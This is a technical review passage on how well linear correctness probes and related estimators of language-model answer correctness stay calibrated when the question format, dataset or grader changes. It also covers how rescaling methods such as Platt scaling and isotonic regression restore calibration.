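Reasoning models add a third position for the probe, between the end of the reasoning and the start of the final answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trained a logistic regression at this position on about 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the reasoning models Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. It tested each on 1,000 questions per dataset, with ten sampled answers per question.

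They chose this token from seven candidates, including the first and last tokens of the answer. It was the only one that gave stable results across models, datasets and temperatures, and it was always close to the best. They don't give separate scores for the seven positions, so it is unclear how much using an answer token would have changed calibration.

This position may do well partly because the model has often already written the answer by then. On TriviaQA, the correct answer appeared somewhere in Qwen's reasoning 76% of the time. The final answer was right in 89% of those cases and in 20% of the others. The probe therefore draws on much more than the question, even though it is read before the final answer.

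The results for Qwen3-14B, all on open-ended questions, were:

| Test set | Model's accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe | AUROC of probe | Brier score of probe | Brier score of always predicting the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.95 | 0.081 | 0.198 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.91 | 0.097 | 0.196 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.83 | 0.177 | 0.246 |
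| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.70 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

On NQ-open, Qwen stated a usable confidence for only 72% of its answers, while the probe scored all of them. The missing scores don't explain the gap in calibration, because the ECE of stated confidence was still 0.42 on the questions for which every method compared had enough usable scores.

EntityQuestions asks for simple facts about people, places and other entities. Qwen's accuracy was 46 percentage points lower there than on TriviaQA, but the probe's ECE hardly changed. Its average score must have fallen by about as much as the accuracy, so the hidden states reflected how much harder the questions were. Using the label-shift formula to correct for the lower share of correct answers would have made the probe's scores far too low, because it would have multiplied their odds by about 0.14, turning a score of 0.7 into 0.24.

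On SimpleQA, the probe's ECE was almost nine times lower than that of stated confidence, but its Brier score was worse than that of a constant prediction of 7%. Someone who knew the model's accuracy on SimpleQA would have done better by predicting that accuracy for every question than by using the probe's probabilities.

Good calibration on new datasets also depended on the probe's layer and training settings, which could not be chosen from TriviaQA results alone. The researchers compared 40 versions of the Qwen probe that differed in these settings but did almost equally well on TriviaQA. The worst had an ECE of 0.164 on NQ-open, about twice that of the probe they used, but was still far better calibrated than stated confidence.

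Although the probe had access to the reasoning behind each answer, it mostly measured whether the model could answer the question. The researchers computed AUROC separately within each question that had both right and wrong answers among its ten samples. For Qwen, this was 0.74 on TriviaQA, 0.59 on NQ-open and 0.56 on SimpleQA. A probe that used only the question tokens would get 0.5. The actual probe separated some right answers from wrong ones, but no better than counting how often the model gave each answer.

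This makes the probe a poor way to choose between answers. With 32 sampled answers per TriviaQA question, the answer with the highest probe score was right 77.8% of the time, and the most common answer 77.1%. At least one of the 32 was right for 87.9% of questions.

The differences in score between answers to the same question may even have been mostly noise. The researchers used the probe's scores to train models to state better confidence. On new datasets, the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113 when the target for each training answer was its own score, and to 0.099 when the target was the average score of all answers to the same question. For Ministral, averaging the scores lowered the ECE from 0.140 to 0.089.

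### The same position with options and with mathematics

The researchers repeated the experiment on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, training a new probe on MMLU instead of using the one from TriviaQA. For Qwen, the new probe had an ECE of 0.030 and an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.085 and 0.73 for stated confidence. This shows that the same position works in both formats, but it doesn't test whether a probe trained on open-ended questions stays calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

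On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options instead of four, the probe's ECE rose to 0.089. Fewer lucky guesses could explain part of this. Under the guess-rate model from earlier, Qwen's accuracy of about 84% on MMLU implies that it guessed on 22% of the questions. Reducing the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 10% would then produce an ECE of 0.22 × 0.15, or about 0.03. Something else probably contributed, such as the different questions or the longer list of options.

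Asking each MMLU question with its options in four different orders revealed errors that the overall ECE had hidden:

| Qwen's usual answer across the four orders | Accuracy | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The same correct option | 99% | 0.91 |
| Depends on the order | 42% | 0.57 |
| The same incorrect option | 4% | 0.67 |

The probe gave consistent mistakes a higher average score than answers that changed with the order, even though the changing answers were right about ten times as often. The overall ECE stayed low because answers from all three groups can get the same score, and the errors partly cancel. The probe probably scores consistent answers as if the model knew them, whether or not they are correct. Open-ended questions that many people get wrong could cause the same problem.

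The researchers also tested Qwen's TriviaQA probe, without retraining, on MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems. The probe still separated correct answers from incorrect ones well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but its ECE was 0.398. Qwen answered 94% of the problems correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.06 of that error. The rest must be underconfidence, which puts the probe's average score between 0.55 and 0.66.

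*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* attributes the failure to the difference in accuracy, 73% on TriviaQA and 94% on MATH-500, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If only the share of correct answers had changed, the average score would have risen above its TriviaQA level of about 0.73, because correct answers tend to score higher, but it fell. The hidden states must also have changed in a way that lowered the scores, perhaps because the model represents mathematical reasoning differently from factual recall. Both datasets are open-ended and the probe read the same token position in each, so keeping the format and position fixed was not enough to keep the probabilities calibrated.

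## From multiple-choice to open-ended questions and back

In the most direct test of a format shift found so far, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked language models the MMLU exam questions, which cover 57 subjects, with and without their answer options. They then applied estimators of correctness trained on one format to the other. They used the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. All six models are small and old by 2026 standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones.

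### Three ways to estimate correctness

Each estimator read the question together with the model's answer and gave the probability that the answer was correct.

| Estimator | What training changes | Where the probability comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | A small neural network | The network, reading the model's last-layer hidden state |
| LoRA | The same network, plus small additions to the language model's weights | The network, as above |
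| LoRA with prompt | The additions to the weights | The model's reply to a written question about whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes |

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the addition. Kapoor and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The original model still writes the answers, and the adapted copy only scores them. Because LoRA changes the hidden states, the two LoRA estimators are not correctness probes in the strict sense.

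A penalty during training kept the adapted copy's predictions close to the original model's. Without it, the mean ECE was 0.299 instead of 0.108, while AUROC hardly differed (0.702 and 0.716). A researcher who checked only AUROC would have seen little reason to include the penalty.

### What happened when the format changed

On multiple-choice questions, the frozen probe beat the methods that needed no training, but good results on open-ended questions required both the adapters and the written question.

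Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder than the reverse. The frozen probe did not transfer well in that direction, but LoRA with the prompt did. When trained on multiple-choice questions, LoRA with the prompt performed almost as well on open-ended questions as when it was trained on them, and better than a frozen probe trained on open-ended data. After the change of format, trained estimators often still beat an untrained baseline, which was the model's probability for "True" relative to "False" when it judged the answer.

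The paper shows these results in a bar chart, and its text doesn't give the numbers or specify whether the frozen probe lost its ranking, its calibration or both. The paper's main ECE results for MMLU come after temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number, so the raw probabilities may have been worse.

It is also unclear which questions the transferred estimators were trained on. Kapoor and colleagues say they trained them on MMLU in one format or the other, but MMLU is not among the 16 training datasets they list. If the training questions came from those datasets, each transfer changed the questions as well as the format. The comparison with an estimator trained in the matching format would still be fair, since both would be tested on new questions.

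A separate programming experiment shows that even LoRA with the prompt, which was trained on data containing no code, could rank answers well but give bad probabilities. Three of the models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy problems, and the researchers counted a solution as correct if it passed every test.

| Model | Correct solutions | ECE, untrained baseline | ECE, LoRA with prompt | AUROC, untrained baseline | AUROC, LoRA with prompt |
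|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3% | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

AUROC improved for all three models, but ECE improved for only one. LLaMA-2 7B solved just two problems, so its AUROC means little. Its ECE is more informative because, at 3% accuracy, almost all of the error must be overconfidence, and the average score must have been at least 0.43.

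### Why open-ended questions may be the harder target

Several differences between the formats could have hurt the frozen probe, but not all of them would hurt it more in one direction.

Lucky guesses should cause equally large calibration errors whether a probe is transferred from multiple-choice to open-ended questions or the other way, because the ECE in the guess-rate model depends only on the size of the difference between the two formats' guess rates.

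Guesses could still make the probe's direction harder to learn. In the earlier example with four options, 27% of the correct answers are guesses, so the average hidden states of correct and incorrect answers are only 73% as far apart as those of known and unknown questions. On open-ended questions without lucky guesses, the two distances are equal. The smaller distance on multiple-choice questions matters most when training data are scarce, so it was probably a minor problem with about 20,000 examples.

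Real models also get different questions right in the two formats, for reasons besides guessing. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) asked models the same questions about audio recordings with and without options. The model was right in both formats in 21% of cases, wrong in both in 15%, right only with options in 19% and right only without them in 6%. The remaining 39%, in which the open-ended answer was partly right, were set aside. In one example of being right only without options, all five models described a recording correctly in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given the options.

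These figures indicate how much the change in labels alone could affect a probe's scores. A probe that perfectly predicted success with options, giving 1 to every success and 0 to every failure, would have an AUROC of 0.61 and an ECE of 0.41 on the open-ended versions of the same questions. A perfect predictor of open-ended success would do about as badly on the multiple-choice versions, with an AUROC of 0.62 and an ECE of 0.41. The loss is large but nearly the same in both directions, so the change in labels can't explain why one direction was harder.

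Another possible cause is that the proposed answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, while an open-ended answer ends in an ordinary word. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, tested whether the symbols in a reply matter when a model judges a written-out answer. The model first answered a question and then judged its answer under different instructions. The researchers learned a direction from the hidden states just before a "Yes" or "No" reply and applied it to other kinds of reply.

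| Instruction | AUROC of the original direction | AUROC of a direction learned for that instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reply with A or B, or in a sentence | Within 0.009 of the next column, on average | Not listed separately |
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| "False" means correct | 0.665 | 0.803 |
| Is the answer *incorrect*? | 0.650 | 0.805 |

The direction performed almost as well with new symbols, but worse when the meaning of the reply was reversed. It therefore seems to mix the model's assessment of the answer with information about the reply the model is about to give. Jang and colleagues largely separated the two without graded answers. They compared hidden states for the same answer under different instructions and found the few directions, typically eight, that accounted for most of the differences. Removing those directions from the original one raised its AUROC under the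 reversed instructions to 0.78–0.80.

These results make it less likely that letters themselves confuse a probe. But the letters in this experiment stood for a verdict on an answer the model had already written out, while in MMLU the letter stands for the answer itself and the model has to connect it to one of the options. The study also measured only AUROC, so the probabilities could have shifted even where the probe still ranked answers well.

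Comparison among options better explains the asymmetry. A model given a list of options can represent how well each one fits, as Wong and colleagues found, and a probe trained on such questions can learn to rely on the contrast between them. For example, the probe might compute a logit of f + 2c, where f reflects how familiar the question is and c reflects how clearly one option beats the rest. Without options, c no longer carries that information, and the probe loses its most heavily weighted signal. A probe trained on open-ended questions can only learn to use f. On multiple-choice questions, it misses the useful information in c, but f is still available.

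The frozen probe may also have recognized the topic of a question, such as chemistry, instead of assessing the answer. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by training LoRA with the prompt on altered data. They kept the labels for the model's real answers but replaced those answers with incorrect options, so only the question could help predict the label. The resulting estimator did about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than one trained on the real answers.

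Another control used classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are a separate model's numerical summaries of a text. On open-ended MMLU, these also did about as well as the frozen probe. The choice of language model mattered less than one might expect, since Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did.

Equal performance suggests that the frozen probe gained little from access to the model's own hidden states, though it doesn't prove that the probe and the controls used the same information. LoRA with the prompt beat a frozen probe trained on open-ended answers, but this is less impressive given that a classifier that never saw the model's hidden states could match that probe.

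Topic alone doesn't explain the asymmetry either, because MMLU questions keep their topics when the options are removed. A combination of factors might explain it. When trained with options, the frozen probe could have learned to use comparisons between them, which are unavailable once the options are removed, whereas training without options would have forced it to use question difficulty, which carries over between formats. This would fit all the results, but it remains a guess because neither control involved transferring an estimator between formats.

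Fairly simple experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could show the options but ask the model to write out its choice, which would remove the letter but still let the model compare the options. They could reduce lucky guesses by counting an answer as correct only if the model chose it in several option orders. *Generalized Correctness Models* compared predictors that saw an MMLU question alone, the question with the chosen letter, or the whole response. Running that comparison with and without options would show how much the question and the letter each contribute to transfer.

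It is also unclear whether LoRA with the prompt transferred because the adapters learned a better signal or because the written question gave both formats the same ending. Jang and colleagues found that asking for a judgment helps even when the language model is frozen. Their direction had an AUROC of 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer and 0.812 after the judgment question. A probe on the frozen model, placed after the written question, could test this, but the three estimators in the 2024 experiment did not include one.

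### What the grader adds to the error

Grading also differs between formats, because free-text answers need a judge, and the judge makes mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers in the 2024 experiment. Grading errors vary widely between subjects, so the averages given earlier are incomplete. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the accuracy measured by each grader and the accuracy measured by humans for answers from LLaMA-2 13B Chat.

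| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Search for the reference answer in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 14.5 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| World religions | 1.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Anatomy | 1.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Chemistry | 1.0 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
| Average | 4.5 | 8.7 | 16.8 |

GPT-4 was the best grader on average but much worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo in philosophy. Errors on individual answers can also cancel out in the figures, because a grader that wrongly accepts ten answers and wrongly rejects ten others still gets the accuracy right.

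To see what such errors do to calibration, suppose a probe gives 0.80 to a group of answers and 80% of them really are correct. The grader rejects 10% of the correct answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. It then marks 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.73 of the answers as correct, and the perfectly calibrated probe appears overconfident by 0.07. If the grader makes the same errors at every score, a true rate of p becomes 0.05 + 0.85p:

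| Share of answers that are correct | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that the grader marks correct | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

A probe trained on these marks learns the values in the lower row. On multiple-choice questions with exact grading, it would be underconfident about its best answers even if nothing else had changed. A probe trained on exactly graded multiple-choice answers would seem overconfident on open-ended questions because of the grader's errors, even though its probabilities would be correct.

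Grading errors also lower the measured AUROC. If 80% of all answers are correct, a probe that separates right from wrong perfectly would have a measured AUROC of only 0.85 with this grader. Open-ended questions can therefore look like the harder target partly because their labels are less accurate. A probe trained on open-ended answers also has an advantage on such questions because it can learn the grader's biases, such as a tendency to reject long replies. Kapoor and colleagues did not test how much of the asymmetry came from grading.

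The choice of matching rule can change accuracy by more than most calibration errors. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, first accepted an answer if it matched a reference answer or if either text contained the other. When they required an exact match, mean accuracy over 15 combinations of model and dataset fell from 0.493 to 0.387 on the same answers.

The stricter rule lowered accuracy. This usually brought accuracy closer to the probability of the answer's tokens in a prompt with only the question, which was below accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations. It increased the error of the confidence that models stated in words, which was above accuracy in all 15. The difference between the two scores' ECEs changed by 0.181 on average, although the answers and the scores stayed the same.

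Grading also affects what a probe learns. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes on Qwen3-8B's short answers using labels from three automatic graders: a word-overlap measure, a model that checks factual consistency, and a Gemini model. Probes trained on the Gemini labels consistently had the highest AUROC, but if Gemini also graded the test answers, that gave them an advantage.

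### Does the probe follow correctness or the model's own judgment?

Even with perfect grading, a probe might learn to detect whether the model believes its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. The two usually agree, so results on ordinary test sets don't show which one the probe detects. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines the cases where they disagree.

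Lu asked four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters open-ended questions whose answers were numbers (mathematics problems) or actors' names (film questions). Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept questions with both right and wrong answers and picked one of each. He recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer, then separately asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. He kept only pairs in which the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers.

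The test compares two of the four possible groups, right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it accepted. A probe that follows correctness should score the first group higher, while one that follows the model's judgment should score the second higher.

The simplest probe used the direction from the average wrong answer to the average right one, with no information about the model's judgments. Lu trained it on one kind of question and tested it on the other. Across all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, the probability that it scored an endorsed wrong answer above a rejected right one ranged from 0.57 to 0.87. Question difficulty can't explain this, because every question supplied one right and one wrong answer.

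Lu then tried to separate the two signals by computing a direction for each from the average hidden states of the four groups:

judgment direction = ½[(right, endorsed − right, rejected) + (wrong, endorsed − wrong, rejected)]

correctness direction = ½[(right, endorsed − wrong, endorsed) + (right, rejected − wrong, rejected)]

The table shows how well each direction predicted its own target on the cases of disagreement when applied to the other kind of question. An AUROC below 0.5 means the direction pointed the wrong way.

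| Model | Learned on → tested on | Judgment direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics → films | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → mathematics | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics → films | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → mathematics | 0.78 | 0.22 |
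| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The judgment direction transferred between multiple-choice and open-ended questions every time, and the correctness direction never did. But the correctness direction also pointed the wrong way on new questions of the same kind in seven of eight cases, which suggests a problem with how the two directions were separated. A likely reason is that the labels "endorsed" and "rejected" ignore how firmly the model judges an answer. It probably endorses right answers more firmly than wrong ones and rejects them less firmly, in which case the correctness direction would still contain some of the model's judgment. The finding that ordinary probes partly follow that judgment doesn't depend on this separation.

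Lu also applied the directions found on open-ended answers to multiple-choice letters. He inserted each candidate letter for MMLU and a two-option version of TruthfulQA as if the model had chosen it, then asked the model to judge it. The judgment direction had an AUROC above 0.5 in all 16 of its tests, from 0.54 to 0.82, while the correctness direction had one below 0.5 in all 16 of its own. Transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice questions was the easier kind in 2024, but Lu's questions changed along with the format. He did not test the reverse transfer or measure calibration.

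The cases of disagreement come from a selected sample, so they don't show how often a probe would err by following the model's judgment in ordinary use. That judgment is often right, so following it is often useful, but doing so becomes a problem for calibration when the judgment is less reliable in the new format.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and endorses 54 of its correct answers and 12 of its wrong ones. A probe that detects only whether the model endorses an answer is calibrated if it assigns endorsed answers a 0.82 probability of being correct and rejected ones 0.18. In a new format, the model again gets 60 right and endorses 54 of them, but it also endorses 28 of the 40 wrong answers. The probe's ECE rises from 0 to 0.16 and its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.60, even though it detects endorsement as accurately as before.

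Changes of this size are plausible. In Phalod's tests, the same model's self-judgment AUROC differed by about as much between two benchmarks. Rewording the request as an audit raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62. Kim and Kang found that models' stated confidence was on average 0.044 higher for their own wrong answers than for another model's wrong answers to the same questions.

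### Later tests that change the format

No published experiment appears to have trained a correctness probe on one format and tested it on the others, using the same questions in all three. Several later studies fill part of this gap.

Srey and colleagues come closest to covering all three formats with newer models. They trained probes on short-answer, yes/no and multiple-choice questions and tested them across seven datasets. On Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, average AUROC fell when probes were tested on a new dataset in the same format, and fell further in a different format. Probes on raw hidden states lost much of their advantage over simpler measures, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. More flexible probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

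But each format had its own datasets, so the subject and difficulty changed along with the format. Those changes alone can hurt a probe's performance. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) found that probes on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B transferred poorly between datasets even when both were multiple-choice or both were short-answer. The average AUROCs reported by Srey and colleagues also combine transfers in both directions, so they can't be used to confirm the asymmetry reported in 2024.

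Other studies keep the questions the same but don't use probes. Kim and Kang asked questions from MMLU and SciQ with and without options and measured token probabilities and stated confidence. Without options, the instruction before an answer made a large difference. The average token probability of the same answers was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced them, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. With options, AUROC changed by only 0.04 on average, but the two instructions were also more alike. Removing options usually also means rewriting the instruction, so some of the apparent effect of format may come from the new wording.

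Some multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", have no single answer without their options. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) compared uncertainty measures in multiple-choice and open-ended formats but left out one benchmark because many of its questions depended on the answer choices. If such questions remained in the open-ended version of MMLU, the model's errors on them would be weak evidence of what it knows.

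True/false versions need similar care. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) turned reasoning problems into true/false questions by supplying a correct or incorrect answer. Models tended to choose "True" or "False" before solving the problem, so the researchers added an instruction to solve it first. Whether the model has solved the problem when a probe reads the hidden state just before the verdict would therefore depend on the instruction, even with the same question and proposed answer.

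## Restoring calibration in a new format

A constant shift or a change in spread doesn't change the order of a probe's scores, so rescaling the scores can repair it. If the probe's direction is wrong, the probe usually has to be retrained. Rescaling takes much less work than retraining, but both need graded answers in the new format, because every repair that avoids them relies on assumptions that a format shift can break.

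### Rescaling the scores

Three common methods keep the probe's weights and change only how its logit z becomes a probability.

Temperature scaling outputs σ(z/T), where z is the logit and T is a single fitted number. A logit of 0 gives 0.5 whatever T is, so temperature scaling can correct the spread of the logits but can't remove a constant shift in them. Platt scaling outputs σ(az + b), where a and b are both fitted, and can correct both.

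Isotonic regression sorts graded answers by score and merges neighboring groups until accuracy never falls as the score rises. For example, it would turn four equal groups with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 into 0.1, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.8. Because it doesn't assume a formula, it can fit any increasing curve, but it usually needs more data than Platt scaling.

Suppose a new format raises every logit by 2 without changing how often the answers are correct. The table shows four equally common logits and the best fits of temperature scaling and Platt scaling.

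| Logit in the new format | Share correct | Raw probability | Temperature scaling (T = 7.5) | Platt scaling (a = 1, b = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Temperature scaling lowers the ECE from 0.36 to 0.21, but only by pushing every score towards 0.5. Platt scaling lowers it to 0, and so would isotonic regression with enough data.

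Suppose instead that the direction is wrong and the four shares fall from 0.73 at a logit of 0 to 0.12 at a logit of 3. Isotonic regression would merge all four groups and output 0.40 for every answer, which gives an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Platt scaling could fit these data perfectly with a = −1 and b = 1, but it would then treat a high score as a sign of error. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies how to recalibrate language models that grade answers, rules this out by requiring a to be at least 0. If the scores contain no information about correctness, no choice of a and b helps.

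Studies of other confidence scores mostly agree with this analysis. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that temperature scaling was generally ineffective and that replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which studied mathematics questions, found that isotonic regression often reduced the ECE the most.

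Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, fitted both methods on only 100 graded answers and tested them on the rest, over 25 random splits. Pinocchio is a separate model with 8 billion parameters that reads a question and an answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. It doesn't use the answering model's hidden states, so it isn't a correctness probe, but its probabilities were also miscalibrated on answers from models it had not been trained on.

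| Answering model | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 0.79 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

Isotonic regression did better for all four models, even with so little data, so the rule that it needs a large sample has exceptions.

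Hayes and colleagues also recalibrated the confidence that models stated in words. Platt scaling reduced its ECE from 0.299 to 0.034, but AUROC stayed at 0.61. The recalibrated probabilities were accurate on average but still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

### Repairs that need no new labels

The easiest option is to reuse a correction fitted on the old data. Kapoor and colleagues fitted temperatures on 2,000 held-out answers from their training mixture and applied them unchanged to the LiveCodeBench programming problems described earlier. LoRA with the prompt was still badly overconfident about LLaMA-2 7B's solutions, with an ECE of 0.464 despite an AUROC of 0.800.

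Temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling could lower all the scores, but fitting its constant would require graded programs.

A temperature fitted on old data can work on new data if the predicted probabilities are too extreme, or too moderate, to the same degree in both. This was the case on the benchmarks where a single temperature largely corrected the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' chat models. When the question format changes, this error may change too, so the old temperature may not work.

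Another repair is to subtract the new format's average hidden state from each hidden state and add the old format's average. This removes any constant vector that the new wording adds, and it requires no grading. It also removes any average shift that reflects a real difference in accuracy between the formats.

A model's accuracy can differ greatly between formats. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 64.4% of MMLU questions correctly with options and 30.1% without them. For simplicity, suppose a probe trained on the multiple-choice version gives every answer in a format the same logit. A calibrated logit would be 0.59 with options and −0.84 without them. Suppose also that the probe correctly lowers its logit because the open-ended questions are harder, but the open-ended wording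 adds 2 to it.

| Open-ended questions | Logit | Probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probe | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.46 too high |
| After subtracting the format's average | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.34 too high |
| After removing only the effect of wording | −0.84 | 0.30 | None |

The subtraction helps a little here because the effect of wording is larger than the real change in difficulty. If wording had no effect, the raw probe's output of 0.30 would be correct, and the subtraction would raise it to 0.64. The average hidden state doesn't show how much of the change comes from wording and how much from difficulty.

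Within one format, subtracting the average shifts every logit by the same amount. This is equivalent to choosing Platt scaling's b without using graded answers, and it can't improve AUROC.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* also tests two statistical corrections that use only ungraded answers from the new setting. One estimates the new share of correct answers under label shift. It starts with a guess at that share, adjusts the odds to match, and uses the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next guess, repeating until the guess stops changing.

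This method can't detect a change in lucky guesses. In the earlier guess-rate example, the probe gives 1.0 to 40% of the answers and 0.25 to the other 60%, both with four options and without them. The average is 0.55, the same as the old accuracy, so the method stops immediately and changes nothing, even though accuracy without options is 40%. The same limit applies to any method that uses only the scores, because the scores are identical in both formats.

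The other correction, importance weighting, gives more weight to old graded answers that resemble the new data. A classifier estimates the probability c that an answer comes from the new data, and each old answer's weight is proportional to c/(1 − c).

When the format changes, the weights depend heavily on the classifier's input. If the input includes the options, the classifier can identify the format almost perfectly, so c is close to 0 for every old answer and none of them resembles the new data. If the input is only the question, which is the same in both formats, every old answer gets the same weight and the correction has no effect.

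### How many graded answers are enough

Estimating average accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 385 randomly chosen answers:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

The required number is largest when accuracy p is 0.5, where n is 384.2. At an accuracy of 30%, 323 answers are enough.

Using a probe's scores can further reduce the number of answers that need grading. Researchers can score every answer, grade a random sample, and correct the average score across all answers by adding the sample's average of outcome minus score. The variance of that difference is at most the Brier score. With a Brier score of 0.17, 262 graded answers would be enough.

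These numbers are for the average alone, which is mainly what b in Platt scaling corrects. Checking calibration across the whole range of scores takes more data, because even a perfectly calibrated probe has a positive ECE on a small sample. The last column below gives the approximate ECE for such a probe with ten bins and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Graded answers | Largest margin of error for average accuracy | ECE from sampling noise alone |
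|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 0.14 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 0.10 |
| 385 | ±5 points | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.03 |

Small samples can still correct large errors. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports substantial improvements with 50 examples, although stable gains on the word-problem datasets GSM8K and SVAMP required more. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* includes corrections fitted on 16 labels from the new setting. With that few labels, the margin of error for average accuracy can reach 25 points.

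Training a new estimator may not take many more labels than recalibrating an old one. Kapoor and colleagues found that about 1,000 graded examples were enough for fine-tuning to beat simpler methods on open-ended MMLU with their small, older models, and that more data helped less after about 5,000. On the newer Qwen3-8B, Srey and colleagues found that probes reached a useful AUROC with about 128 to 256 examples from the dataset they were tested on.

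A probe can have a useful AUROC and still give poorly calibrated probabilities, as Mishra and colleagues found with medical probes. Anyone who retrains a probe on a few hundred answers should therefore hold some of them out for Platt scaling.

### Training on several tasks or formats

Researchers can also train on varied data from the start. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) classifier, which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly, either on trivia or on four tasks together. The four were trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of story completion. These results are for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters:

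| Test set | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The LAMBADA score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would give. The classifier trained on trivia gave almost every LAMBADA question a low probability.

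On arithmetic, the classifier trained on trivia ranked questions well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the classifier trained on all four tasks. Much of that gap was probably miscalibration that rescaling could have fixed.

Most of the improvements came from training on the same task as the test. On GSM8K, the only task new to both classifiers, training on four tasks improved the ranking and reduced the calibration error, but confidence went from mostly too low to too high. A correction fitted for the first classifier would have made the second one worse.

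All five tasks are open-ended, so the task changes but the question format does not. A probe might also benefit less than P(IK) did, because its language model stays frozen.

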